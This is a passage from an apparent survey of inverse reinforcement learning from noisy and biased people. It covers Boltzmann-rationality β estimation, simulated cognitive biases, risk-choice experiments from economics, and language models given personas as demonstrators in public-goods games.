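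Ghosal and colleagues found the same reversal in their gridworld when all three kinds of feedback had the same β. Demonstrations were the most informative when the person was reliable, but less informative than comparisons when the person was noisy. This surprised them, since a demonstration is a choice among all possible routes. In a small example they constructed, demonstrations were less informative when there were many mediocre options, and comparisons were less informative when the reward had many unknown dimensions, because the learner might ask about the wrong dimension.

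In earlier work, Jeon and colleagues also chose feedback by information gain, and found that it was best to start with demonstrations and then use comparisons for fine-tuning. Other researchers had already built that order into their methods. But according to Ghosal and colleagues, this order can be wrong when people demonstrate poorly.

### When a low β̂ leads to the wrong question

In the canteen, the learner can lose more information by underestimating β than by overestimating it. If the true β is 5 and the learner assumes 1, it offers two dishes and gains at most 0.33 nats, instead of the 1.15 it would have gained by offering the whole menu. If the true β is 1 and the learner assumes 5, it offers the whole menu and gains at most 0.03 nats instead of 0.06. These figures apply when the learner interprets the answer with the correct β, so they measure only the information lost by asking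 the wrong question.

Ghosal and colleagues compared four learners to separate the effect of β̂ on choosing questions from its effect on interpreting answers. The simulated person had a β of 10 for comparisons, 1 for emergency stops and 0.1 for demonstrations, while the default was 1 for all three. One learner used the correct values for both steps, one used the default for both, and the other two each used the correct values for one step and the default for the other.

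Having the correct β values mattered most for choosing questions. A learner that used them for this mainly selected comparisons. Interpreting the answers with the default then did little harm, even though it made β̂ ten times too low. But a learner that chose questions with the default could not take into account that comparisons were by far the most reliable feedback.

The advice to err on the low side therefore applies to feedback the learner already has. It is less safe when the learner is choosing what to ask. This test can't show how much of the damage came from underestimation, because the default was ten times too low for comparisons but also ten times too high for demonstrations, and both errors hide the advantage of comparisons.

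In a second test, the default of 10 was too high for every type of feedback. The true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for emergency stops. The learner with the default still asked mostly for demonstrations, which were the most reliable feedback, but it treated them as far more reliable than they were. Using the correct values to interpret the answers mattered more than in the first test. In a third test, the default was again too high, but comparisons were the most reliable feedback. Errors in choosing the type of feedback and in interpreting the answers both did substantial harm.

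A wrong β̂ need not affect which question the learner chooses when all the questions are of the same kind. Villin and colleagues let a learner choose the environment in which an expert gives the next demonstration. Their rule compares the information each environment would provide with the information already collected. If the learner is free to rescale the reward, a wrong β̂ multiplies both quantities by the same factor, so the rule selects the same environment. In their simulated mazes, where the learner knew β, 20 demonstrations in mazes chosen by this rule worked as well as 100 when the learner cycled through the mazes.

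## Simulations in which biased people are treated as noisy

The Boltzmann demonstrators in the previous section made only random errors. Researchers have also simulated people who plan badly in a consistent way, for example by ignoring anything far in the future. They then gave the simulated behavior to a learner that still assumed the Boltzmann model. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) used simulated people in *Human irrationality* because nobody knows a real person's true reward, and an experimenter who inferred it from the person's behavior or reports would first have to assume which biases the person has.

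### Changing one term of the Bellman update

A planning program can work out how good each state is by repeating the Bellman update:

V(s) ← max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

Here V(s) is the value of state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The program starts with V = 0 for every state, and with each pass V accounts for rewards one step further into the future. When the values stop changing, the best action in each state is the one that gives the maximum.

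Chan and colleagues create a biased person by altering one part of this formula:

| Bias | What changes | Effect on planning |
|---|---|---|
| Myopia | γ is smaller, or the program stops after h updates | Distant rewards count for little or nothing |
| Optimism | Each probability P is multiplied by exp(ω × the value of the outcome) and rescaled | Good outcomes seem more likely |
| Illusion of control | Each P is raised to a power n above 1 and rescaled | The likeliest outcome seems almost certain |
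| Loss aversion | A gain of x counts as log(1 + x), a loss of x as −c log(1 + x) | With c above 1, losses outweigh equal gains |
| Attention to extremes | The sum of present and future reward becomes max(R, (1 − α)R + αV) | The best moment matters more than the total |

With ω = 1, for example, a person who has equal chances of outcomes worth 0 and 2 plans as if the better outcome had an 88% chance.

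The walker in the park shows how such a bias can mislead a learner. The path, the lawn and the flower bed were worth 8.1, 7.1 and 6.1 with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. If the walker plans with γ = 0.5 instead, he values them at 2.5, 3.1 and 2.1, so he crosses the lawn every day. A learner that assumes γ = 0.9 can explain this as good planning only if the lawn penalty is below 0.9, although the true penalty is 1.9.

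### When learning is worse than keeping the prior

Chan and colleagues first tested these biases in 20 randomly generated decision problems. Each problem had ten states and two actions, and each action could lead to either of two states. Three of the states gave a reward, and each reward had four possible values, so there were 64 candidate reward functions. With so few candidates, the learner could compute its posterior exactly, so none of its mistakes came from approximation. It observed 3, 15 or 30 actions.

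The learner's score is its log loss, which is −log of the probability it gives to the true reward. If the 64 candidates start out equally likely, a learner that never updates has a log loss of log 64, or 4.16. A learner that becomes certain of a false reward can have a much higher loss, because log loss has no upper limit.

When the learner assumed the Boltzmann model with β̂ = 10, its log loss was much higher than with the correct model of the bias, and in some cases higher than if it had kept its prior. This increase was also much larger than the differences in log loss between correctly modeled biases.

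A gridworld simulation shows how observing someone can make the learner's beliefs worse. The grid is a 5-by-5 field of ice with some holes and two reward squares, each worth between 0 and 4. In one example, a person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to the bottom reward because the top one is too far away for them to consider. The Boltzmann learner assumes that the person compared the two and infers that the top reward cannot be much larger. But the walk contains no information about the top reward, so the learner should have kept its prior on it.

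The same thing happens in the park. Suppose the learner starts with even odds on the true lawn penalty of 1.9 and a penalty of 0, for a log loss of 0.69. It then observes the myopic walker cross the lawn once. With β̂ = 10 and an assumed γ of 0.9, it gives the true penalty a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and its log loss rises to 10. If it used the walker's actual discount factor, it would predict this walk under either penalty, and its log loss would stay at 0.69.

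### A rough model of the bias often suffices

Chan and colleagues also tested learners that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength. In many cases these learners did much better than the Boltzmann learner. Some learners did better even when they assumed a different but related type of bias. For example, inference still improved when the learner assumed a low discount factor but the person actually looked only a fixed number of steps ahead, or the other way round.

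In the park, crossing the lawn is the best plan if the lawn penalty is below 10γ(1 − γ). With the true penalty of 1.9, this holds for every γ between about 0.26 and 0.74, so the learner can misjudge the walker's discount factor within that range without ruling out the true reward. (Below 0.26, the walker values the café too little to put up with the lawn first.) A learner that assumes the walker looks only two moves ahead also does not rule out the true reward, because the lawn leads to the café within two moves and the path does not. But this learner would accept any penalty up to 9, so it learns less from the walk than it should.

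### What a known bias can reveal

If the learner knows the bias, biased behavior can be more informative than rational behavior. Suppose the lawn penalty is either 1.9 or 5. A far-sighted walker (γ = 0.9) takes the path in both cases, so the learner can't infer the penalty from that choice. A myopic walker (γ = 0.5) crosses the lawn if the penalty is 1.9 and takes the path if it is 5. But if the candidates are 0 and 1.9, the myopic walker crosses in both cases, and only the far-sighted walker's choice depends on the penalty. Whether myopia helps the learner therefore depends on which penalties it has to tell apart.

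A learner that watched both walkers and knew their discount factors could infer that the penalty is between 0.9 and 2.5, but it could not narrow the penalty to that range by watching only one of them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies the harder problem in which several experts share a reward but have different, unknown discount factors. It finds that in many applications the data can identify both the reward and the discount factors.

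In Chan and colleagues' random problems, every bias except loss aversion was more informative than rational behavior at one or more strengths, if the learner knew the bias exactly. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, were less informative. The most informative bias was optimism with ω = 3.16, followed by illusion of control with n = 0.1. That value of n produces the opposite of an illusion of control, because it turns probabilities of 90% and 10% into about 55% and 45%.

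They also prove that a learner can infer some rewards from Boltzmann choices that it couldn't infer from perfect ones. Suppose one action is worth θ, some positive whole number, and the other is worth 0. A rational person takes the first action whatever θ is. A Boltzmann person takes it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βθ)), which is different for every θ. The learner must know β to recover θ, because behavior depends only on the product βθ. Even when β is known to be 1, a learner needs about 1,200 choices on average to favor a true θ of 5 over 6 by 20 to 1.

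Their driving simulation is closer to a practical case. A driver wants to merge into a lane between two slower cars, and the learner must infer how much the driver cares about speed. The driver plans 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, and the learner knows which. The first two rows come from Bayesian inference over four candidate rewards, and the other two from a method that returns a single estimate:

| Measure | Horizon of 3 | Horizon of 5 | Horizon of 7 |
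|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.690 | 0.824 | 1.383 |
| Information gained (nats) | 0.696 | 0.562 | 0.004 |
| Similarity to true weights | 0.999 | 0.940 | 0.350 |
| Share of best return | 0.939 | 0.981 | 0.856 |

With a horizon of 7, the driver merges between the cars under all four rewards, so the learner gains almost no information about the reward. With the shorter horizons, a driver who cares enough about speed overtakes by going off the road. Behavior that separates two of the rewards from the other two would give 0.693 nats, and behavior that separates one from the other three would give 0.562 nats. These values closely match the gains for horizons of 3 and 5.

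The similarity scores are less convincing, because Chan and colleagues started that method's search at the true weights to keep it from getting stuck. The highest return also came from a horizon of 5, although the estimated weights were closer to the true ones at a horizon of 3. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to demonstrate myopically so that robots learn more. But a robot would benefit only if it knew how myopic the person was, and the informative demonstration in this example involves leaving the road.

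### Fitting β to biased people

Ghosal and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion about the Boltzmann model. They simulated myopia, attention to extremes, and optimism or pessimism in their colored gridworld. Their simulated people also made random errors, because they applied the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 to the distorted values. As before, one learner used β̂ = 1 and another used a value fitted in advance, but the third was now given the true bias.

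When people were myopic or attended to extremes, fitting β̂ reduced the regret from demonstrations, though often not to the level of the learner that knew the bias. When people were optimistic or pessimistic, fitting did not reduce regret, which grew with the strength of the bias. When Ghosal and colleagues combined myopia with attention to extremes, regret was 0.37 with β̂ = 1, 0.11 with the fitted value and 0.05 with the true model. The last two have standard errors of 0.08 and 0.10, so their difference could be due to chance.

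Suppose the walker plans with γ = 0.5 and then chooses by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. The walker takes the path 29% of the time, the lawn 52% and the flower bed 19%. A learner that is given the true rewards during calibration but assumes γ = 0.9 fits a β̂ of about 0.14, because the choices look almost random under that assumption.

The learner then compares two possible lawn penalties for a walker like this one, the true value of 1.9 and a false value of 0. With the default β̂ of 1, each walk adds an average of 0.12 nats of evidence for the false value. With the fitted β̂ of 0.14, it adds 0.04. After five walks, the odds for the false value are typically 1.8 to 1 with the default and 1.2 to 1 with the fitted β̂. After a hundred, they are about 150,000 to 1 and 75 to 1. Fitting β̂ slows the error, which can be enough when there is little data, but the learner still moves toward the wrong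 reward as data accumulates. Ghosal and colleagues gave their learners only five pieces of feedback, so their results do not show how well a fitted β̂ works with many more.

The effect of fitting also depended on the type of feedback. Fitting helped with comparisons from myopic people, though over a narrower range of discount factors, but made little difference with emergency stops. Ghosal and colleagues also note that a person who misjudges where actions lead will give poor demonstrations but can still compare two finished routes, because the outcomes are visible. A robot designed to account for this could ask for comparisons and avoid the bias.

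### Why a good fit does not guarantee the right reward

Ghosal and colleagues tried two diagnostics to explain when fitting works. They computed both from the simulated person's full policy, which is equivalent to having unlimited data.

One diagnostic measures whether β̂ transfers between tasks. For every candidate reward, they found the β̂ that best describes a person with that reward and that bias, and measured how much these values vary. If they vary little, a value fitted on one reward should suit another. The variation was small for myopia and larger for optimism, which matches the regret results. But for attention to extremes, the variation was small at every strength of the bias, and fitting β̂ did worse than using the true model at the strengths where the variation was smallest.

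The other diagnostic measures how well any Boltzmann policy can imitate the biased person. It holds the true reward fixed and computes the KL divergence from the person's policy to the Boltzmann policy for each of many other rewards. Some Boltzmann policies came close to the myopic person's policy, but none came close to that of a person with extreme optimism or pessimism. With a discount factor of 0.1, both diagnostics looked excellent, yet the fitted learner still did worse than the one that knew the bias.

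In that case, all the candidate rewards had nearly the same divergence, so the learner could not choose among them. A very low β̂ can produce this pattern because every reward then predicts nearly random choices, which fits a nearly random person well. The candidates also had about the same divergence for the strongly optimistic person, but they all fitted that person badly.

The learner can identify the reward only if the divergences differ, whatever their overall size. Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting for attention to extremes did about as well as the true model when the divergences were widely spread. But a wide spread is not always enough, because a false reward may have the smallest divergence, as one did for the woman who kept to the old road.

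### How the two sets of results fit together

Chan and colleagues conclude that researchers should probably stop assuming rationality, while Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the Boltzmann model is useful even for biased people. Most of the disagreement comes from β̂. Chan and colleagues fix it at 10, while Ghosal and colleagues compare a default of 1 with a fitted value. In the park, a single walk across the lawn raised the log loss from 0.69 to 10 with β̂ = 10. The same walk would have raised the loss to 1.33 with β̂ = 1 and to 0.78 with the fitted value of 0.14.

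Another test by Ghosal and colleagues supports this explanation. Lowering the default for myopic demonstrations from 1 to 0.5 brought its regret closer to that of the fitted value and the true model, while raising it to 5 increased its regret.

The papers also use different measures. Log loss grows without limit as a learner becomes certain of a false reward. Regret counts only the reward lost by acting on the inference, which can be small if the false reward leads to nearly the right behavior. The two results don't contradict each other, and in both papers a correct model of the bias generally works better than the Boltzmann model.

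A more recent method lets β̂ differ from one choice to the next. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* uses a language model to estimate the probability D that a bias influenced a person's choice between two answers, and sets

β̂ = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D))),

where t is a threshold and k controls how sharply β̂ falls once D passes it. Its simulated people preferred the biased answer three times out of four. With any single positive β̂, a learner would conclude that the biased answer is better. If it can identify the biased choices, it reaches the opposite conclusion once their β̂ is less than a third of the β̂ for the rest. The work of recognizing the bias has moved to the language model, which was sometimes systematically wrong about a type of bias. For one of the two datasets, the researchers corrected this with 20 labeled examples of each type.

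### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues asked whether a learner could infer the bias. Behavior alone is not enough, because a person who maximizes a reward acts exactly like one who minimizes its negative. A planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behavior is also consistent with any reward. They therefore assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. The learner also either knew the person's reward in some of the tasks or assumed that the person was close to optimal.

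They represented the person's planning with a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers approximate repeated Bellman updates. The network takes a map and a reward as input and outputs a policy. Training adjusts the network until its policies match the person's. To infer an unknown reward, the learner holds the network fixed and adjusts the reward until the policy it outputs matches the observed behavior.

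The tests used 14-by-14 gridworlds with seven reward squares and 8,000 observed policies. When the learner was given the rewards for 7,000 of the policies, it trained the network on those and inferred the rewards behind the other 1,000. When it was given no rewards, it first trained the network on simulated optimal behavior and then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

There were twelve kinds of demonstrator: an optimal one, two hyperbolic discounters, a myopic one, an overconfident one, an underconfident one, and a version of each with Boltzmann noise. The score is the percentage of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner earns with the inferred reward. Averaging the published scores separately for demonstrators without and with noise gives:

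| Learner's model of the person | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal behavior | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network trained on Boltzmann behavior | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network trained on the person, some rewards known | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network trained on the person, no rewards known | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact planner instead of a network | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

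Learning how the person plans scored higher on average than either fixed assumption, but much of the gain came from correctly modeling whether the person's behavior was noisy. A learner that assumed optimal behavior for the demonstrators without noise and Boltzmann behavior for the others would average 85.7, less than 4 points below the best learned model. The large gains from learning the bias itself came with the noisy hyperbolic discounters, where the score rose from about 76 under the Boltzmann assumption to nearly 99.

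The network also planned poorly. For the optimal demonstrator, the exact planner scored 98.1, the learned model given some known rewards scored 86.9, and the one given none scored 88.5. (The main text gives 86.2 for the last score, but the full results list that figure for a variant that trains the network and the rewards in turn.) Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. Their full results support this for demonstrators without noise, where an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person averaged about 9 points more than the learned models. The exact planner did badly with noisy demonstrators because it treated random errors as deliberate choices.

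The assumption that people are close to optimal was essential. Without initial training on optimal behavior, the version that learned the network and rewards together inferred rewards that were almost useless for planning, and it earned only 2.6% of the maximum reward. Yet it predicted an optimal demonstrator's moves in new gridworlds 72.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the version that had this training.

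### Newer methods for biased demonstrators

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, do not use a planning network. They train a model to predict reward directly from behavior, using examples in which the reward is known. Because the training minimizes squared error, with enough data the model approximates the posterior mean, which is the average reward given the behavior, and nobody has to describe the bias. The model scored close to the maximum on the benchmark of Shah and colleagues and also worked in simulated robot tasks. But the people it is later used on must behave like those in the training examples, and the rewards in those examples must be known. An experimenter can meet the second requirement in a game by assigning the rewards, but cannot assign what a person wants at home.

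*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) simulates drivers who plan with only some of the objects on the road in mind. One driver tends to overlook ice, so it drives over two icy patches between traffic cones about equally often. Banerjee and colleagues gave an ordinary IRL learner the true reward and let it fit β̂, a lapse rate, a discount factor and a bonus for driving on ice between cones. Even so, its best imitation was much noisier than the driver, sometimes failed to reach the goal, and largely avoided the second patch. They chose this scenario to show that such failures can happen, so it is not evidence of how common they are.

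Forgetting can also look like noise. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) simulates a person who must look at an object in one room, remember it, and walk to the matching exit. Each memory of the object may disappear at any step. When the forgetting rate is high, the person goes back to check the object, and a learner that assumed perfect memory might conclude that the person likes that room. Zhu and colleagues infer the forgetting rate by simulating many possible memories and keeping those that best explain each action. After 100 steps, the average error was 0.0087 on a scale from 0 to 1. The task made inference easier because the true rate was always one of eleven values that the learner considered, and the learner knew both the reward and how memories fade.

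Both of these methods infer the limitation when the reward is known, but IRL usually has to infer the reward as well. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, infer both the reward and how far ahead a person plans, which may change from moment to moment. In recordings of people playing a street-crossing game, their method correctly predicted 64.7% of actions, compared with 54.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. In recordings of a driving game, it correctly predicted 71.8%, compared with 62.9% for the standard method.

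The inferred rewards changed much less. Their correlation with the standard method's rewards was about 0.75 in the street-crossing game and 0.86 in the driving game, not far below the correlation between repeated runs of the new method. As with the taxi drivers, better predictions do not show that the inferred rewards are more accurate. A program that copied the players' actions without inferring any reward predicted those actions better than either method, at 68.9% and 79.4%.

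## Evidence from the choices of real people and language models

Nobody knows the true reward for real people, such as the players in those recorded games. Researchers can partly get around this by assigning people a goal and checking whether a learner recovers it. They can also let people follow their own preferences and check whether the inferred preferences change with the noise model or the options offered. If they change, at least one inference is wrong, although the test may not show which.

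### Seven people on a slippery grid

In a small user study, Ghosal and colleagues assigned five reward functions to each of seven people, aged 21 to 58, in the colored gridworld from the simulations. The screen showed how many points each color was worth, and reaching the goal within 25 steps earned another 250 points. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each reward function.

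The demonstrations were hard on purpose. The marker moved six times a second and kept sliding in its last direction if the person pressed no key. For the comparisons, people had as much time as they liked and saw both routes drawn on the map, with a count of the steps spent on each color.

Ghosal and colleagues tested the learner on each reward function using a β̂ fitted to the same person's feedback on the other four, for a total of 35 trials across people and reward functions. The fitted value did better than the default of β̂ = 1 when the learner used demonstrations (p = 0.02). It made no significant difference with comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The improvement was clearest when the learner chose between the two kinds of feedback (p = 0.0001). All three results agree with the simulations, in which the default did the most harm when feedback was noisy or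 when the learner had to decide what to ask.

The p-values may overstate the evidence. The published error bars treat the 35 trials as independent, but each person contributed five of them. If the t-tests did the same, and results from the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the true standard errors are about 1.5 times as large as those used in the tests. The p-value for demonstrations then rises above 0.1, while the one for choosing feedback stays below 0.05.

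It is also not fully clear from the study why the comparisons were so reliable, because everyone gave all 25 demonstrations first and so had already practiced with the reward functions. The participants' errors were mainly errors of control under time pressure, with the points visible, so the study gives little evidence about people who err through habit or temptation while pursuing their own goals.

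### Mistakes that look like caution

Economists often measure people's attitudes to risk with lists of choices. Each row of a list might offer either a sure £10 or a coin flip that pays a prize or nothing. The prizes might be £18, £22, £24, £26 and £28 in one list, and £12, £14, £16, £18 and £22 in another. A woman who cares only about the average payout takes the sure £10 whenever the prize is below £20, so she makes one safe choice in the first list and four in the second.

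Now suppose she loses concentration on a share e of the rows and picks at random there. The first list gives her four chances to play safe by mistake and only one chance to gamble by mistake. Her expected number of safe choices is

1 × (1 − e/2) + 4 × e/2 = 1 + 1.5e.

In the second list, she makes 4 − 1.5e safe choices on average. If e is 0.4, her average is 1.6 in the first list and 3.4 in the second. An observer who ignores mistakes would conclude from the first list that she dislikes risk and from the second that she enjoys it.

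Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, used this effect to question the common finding that people who score lower on intelligence tests are more averse to risk. The experiments that suggested this used lists like the first one, so low scorers might only have been making more mistakes. If so, a list like the second should reverse the correlation.

According to the 2013 working-paper version, Andersson and colleagues invited a random sample of Danish adults to make choices over the internet for real money. Each list had ten rows, and every lottery had two equally likely payouts. The safer lottery in the first list paid 30 or 50 kroner, and the riskier one paid 5 kroner or a prize that rose from 60 to 220. In the second list, the safer lottery paid 25 or 45 kroner, and the riskier one's prize rose from 40 to 215.

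A mildly risk-averse person, for whom x kroner are worth x^0.7, should make three safe choices in the first list and seven in the second. If that person picks at random on a share e of the rows, the average number of safe choices moves toward five in both lists, to 3 + 2e in the first and 7 − 2e in the second.

The correlation did reverse. Among the 1,756 people who completed the first list, those who solved more of 20 intelligence-test puzzles made fewer safe choices (a correlation of −0.07). Among the 1,142 who completed the second list, those who solved more puzzles made more safe choices (+0.11). Both counts leave out people who chose the same side in every row. The 905 people in both groups show the same reversal (−0.12 and +0.08). Their test scores were the same for both lists, so the two correlations can't both reflect a link between intelligence and attitude to risk.

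These effects are small. A difference of one standard deviation in test scores went with a change of 0.14 to 0.20 safe choices out of ten. But with more than a thousand people, even a small bias can produce a false conclusion about a group with high statistical significance.

Andersson and colleagues then combined the two lists and fitted a utility function with random errors. When they assumed the same noise level for everyone, people with higher scores appeared less risk averse. That relationship disappeared when they let the noise level vary with the score, and people with higher scores had less noise in their choices. An IRL learner that uses one β̂ for a whole population could likewise mistake differences in reliability for differences in what people want.

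Random mistakes could explain the reversal, but so could a habit of switching from the safe option to the risky one near the middle of a list, whatever the amounts. Earlier experiments had suggested that some people do this, and it would also move the number of safe choices toward five in both lists. The reversal is therefore strong evidence that errors distorted the measured preferences, but it does not show whether the errors were random or systematic. Andersson and colleagues recommend using several lists with different switching points, which should help with either kind of error because the distortions go in opposite directions.

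### Caution that looks like a taste for gambling

A noise model can also make the measured attitude to risk wrong when nobody is distracted. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, consider a choice between a sure $5 and a gamble that pays $60 with a probability of 10% and $1 otherwise. They use a standard utility function,

u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1 − r),

where r measures risk aversion and log x replaces the formula at r = 1. A person with r = 0 cares only about the average payout and prefers the gamble. Above an r of about 0.19, the person prefers the sure $5, and a higher r means a stronger dislike of risk.

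The table shows what happens when a person with a given r chooses according to the Boltzmann model with β = 1. The last column shows an alternative noise model.

| Risk aversion r | Utility advantage of the sure $5 | Chance of gambling, Boltzmann noise | Chance of gambling, noise in r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.90 | 87% | 55% |
| 0.19 | 0.03 | 49% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 1.27 | 22% | 36% |
| 2 | 0.70 | 33% | 14% |
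| 5 | 0.22 | 44% | 0.8% |

Under the Boltzmann model, the chance of gambling falls until r reaches about 0.75 and then rises again, because a higher r also compresses the utility scale. At r = 5, every amount above $1 has a utility between −0.25 and 0, so the advantage of the sure $5 can't exceed 0.25, however much the person dislikes the gamble. The noise stays the same size, so it hides most of that advantage.

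Larger stakes make the problem worse. If every amount is 100 times larger, a person with r = 0.5 practically never gambles, but a person with r = 2 gambles 49.8% of the time.

A learner that assumes this model can't infer r reliably from the original choice. If someone gambles 33% of the time, r could be 0.32 or 2. If someone always refuses the gamble, the learner's best estimate of r is 0.75, even if that person would also refuse much better gambles. Changing β̂ doesn't help, because β̂ multiplies the utility advantage by the same number at every r, so the advantage is still largest at r = 0.75. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the reversal occurs for every pair of gambles where one is riskier, under either of the two standard families of utility functions. It also occurs with any other independent noise added to the utilities, including normally distributed noise.

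They solve this by putting the noise in r. Before each choice, the person's r shifts by a random amount, and the person then chooses perfectly. In the last column of the table, where these shifts follow a logistic distribution, the chance of gambling falls steadily as r rises. But this model gives probability zero to any choice that is worse at every value of r, such as taking $4 when $5 is on offer. A single such choice would rule out every candidate unless the model also allowed for lapses.

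Another solution is to adjust the noise to the stakes. Andersson and colleagues did this in their utility model by dividing the utility advantage by the range of utilities on offer. For the gamble above, the advantage of the sure $5 is 18% of the range at r = 0.75, 71% at r = 2 and 90% at r = 5, so the reversal disappears. Apesteguia and Ballester note that this method does not solve the problem in general when gambles have more than three possible outcomes.

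They also used an earlier experiment with 253 people to measure how much the choice of noise model matters in practice. The estimated r was 0.66 with noise in the utilities and 0.75 with noise in r. The gap was wider for the most risk-averse participants, as the theory predicts, with estimates of 1.46 and 1.87. The comparison shows how sensitive the estimates are to the noise model, but not which estimate is right, because nobody knows these people's true attitudes to risk.

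IRL can have the same problem, because it uses the same choice rule. The learner is at risk when an unknown parameter changes both the shape and the scale of the reward, as a discount factor also does. Apesteguia and Ballester find a similar reversal for patience, but their two estimates of people's yearly discount rate were nearly identical (0.27 and 0.26). The amounts in such experiments are usually not far enough apart in time for the reversal to matter.

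### Language models as demonstrators

Language models are convenient demonstrators because researchers can tell them what to value and ask them the same question many times. A person who answers a question ten times remembers the earlier answers, so the ten answers may reflect only one decision. A language model given a fresh prompt each time doesn't remember its earlier answers, although the same flaw in its reasoning may recur every time.

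Abels and colleagues studied three models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model played three kinds of two-player game against a simple program whose rule was given in the prompt. Games lasted one to five rounds, and in every round both players received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10. In the public goods game, the number was how many tokens to contribute, and contributing lowered a player's own earnings but raised the players' combined earnings. In the collective-risk game, the players could lose some of their remaining tokens if they together contributed too little. In the common-pool game, they drew on a shared resource that could collapse.

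For each game, Abels and colleagues created 500 scenarios. They ran 100 of them ten times each and the other 400 once. They did this for each model without a persona and with each of 24 personas, which are written instructions about what to care about. This came to about 315,000 games in total.

They described the preferences with the utility function

U = [θ_m((1 − a)X + aY) − θ_eq|X − Y| + θ_env E] / 10,

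where X is the model's own money, Y is the other player's and E is the effect on the environment. The altruism parameter a runs from 0 for a selfish player to 1 for one who cares only about the other player's money. The three weights cover money, inequality and the environment, and their sizes must sum to 1. This constraint fixes the scale of the reward, so the choices can also determine β.

The choice rule allows for several kinds of error at once:

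P(action) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − w) × P_full + w × P_one] + ε/11.

P_full and P_one are both Boltzmann probabilities with the same β. P_full is based on all the remaining rounds, with a discount factor for later ones, while P_one is based only on the current round. The parameter w is the probability of planning only for the current round, and ε is the lapse rate. Both probabilities also include a tendency to repeat or avoid the previous action. Abels and colleagues estimated all these parameters together with the preferences. They note that β doesn't separate poor evaluation of the options from inconsistent choice among them, because it covers both.

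### How a planning error can look like a preference

One of their public goods games shows why the error terms matter. Suppose each contributed token returns 0.6 tokens to the giver and 0.9 to the other player. The program contributes nothing in the first of two rounds, then copies the model's first contribution in the second. If the model contributes all 10 tokens in the first round, it loses 4 immediately and gains 9 in the second. Over both rounds, the model and the program each earn 5 more. Any far-sighted player who cares about money, whether selfish or altruistic, should therefore contribute. A selfish player who considers only the current round keeps the tokens to avoid losing 4.

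At one of the study's standard settings for this game, each token contributed causes 0.65 units of environmental harm, so the two contributions of 10 tokens cause 13 units. The model is selfish and short-sighted, but a learner that assumes it plans perfectly will misread its refusal to contribute. If the model gives any weight to money, the utility function lets the learner explain the refusal only by inferring that the model puts at least 28% of its weight on the environment.

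With the full choice rule, the learner can instead infer short-sighted planning, or a discount factor below about 0.44. It needs other games to distinguish these explanations from concern for the environment. When contributions help the environment, the selfish, short-sighted model still predicts no contribution, but a model with a strong enough concern for the environment predicts one. Abels and colleagues included both kinds of game.

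### How well the personas came through

The personas come close to a known reward, and the inferred preferences broadly matched them:

| Preference | Intended value | Average estimate from the games |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 0 | 0.05 |
| Altruism | 1 | 0.93 |
| Weight on inequality | −1 | −0.99 |
| Weight on inequality | −0.5 | −0.27 |
| Weight on inequality | 1 | 0.98 |
| Weight on money | 1/3 | 0.47 |
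| Weight on money | 1/2 | 0.48 |
| Weight on money | 1 | 0.98 |

A negative weight on inequality means that the persona likes a large gap between the players. The estimates reflected the extreme values well but hardly distinguished a weight of 1/3 on money from a weight of 1/2. These are averages over personas that also differed in other ways, so individual personas may have been easier to tell apart.

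The estimates also varied between games. For the persona that cared only about the environment, the average environmental weight was 0.99 in the collective-risk game and 0.88 in the public goods game, but 0.42 in the common-pool game. Perhaps the models cared less about the environment in that game. They may also have failed to work out how their choices would affect the shared resource, an error that the choice rule only partly accounts for. Knowing the persona isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because the models may not have adopted exactly the values they were told to hold.

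### What the error terms add

Abels and colleagues tested the full model on scenarios they had left out of the fitting. It predicted choices better than each of four alternatives:

| Alternative | Preferences | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed at the persona's values | Almost none |
| 2 | Fixed at the persona's values | β fitted, perfect planning |
| 3 | Fixed at the persona's values | All error terms fitted |
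| 4 | Fitted | Almost none |

The fourth alternative, which removes the error terms, made worse predictions. The comparison does not measure how far the estimated preferences moved, which matters most for IRL, but the example with the short-sighted player shows that they could move far.

The test is also easy to pass, because "almost none" means noise so low that β is 10,000. At that value, a choice that costs a selfish player a tenth of a token has a relative probability of e^−100, so any model that allows for ordinary mistakes should do better. A more informative comparison would use a model that fits both the preferences and β but assumes perfect planning and no lapses. None of the four alternatives does this, so the results strongly support including some noise but do not show that the richer form of noise improves on the plain Boltzmann model.

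The third alternative is a fairer comparison because it has the same error terms as the full model. The full model still predicted better, which suggests that the language models' choices reflected somewhat different priorities from those in their instructions. The fitted preferences may also reflect errors that the choice rule leaves out.

Abels and colleagues also gave the models ten established tests of preferences and five of their own design. The tests included dividing money with a stranger and choosing between money and a donation to an environmental cause. Without a persona, all three models gave the other person's money about as much weight as their own in these tests. In the games, their estimated altruism was close to zero, and their concern for the environment was also lower than in the tests.

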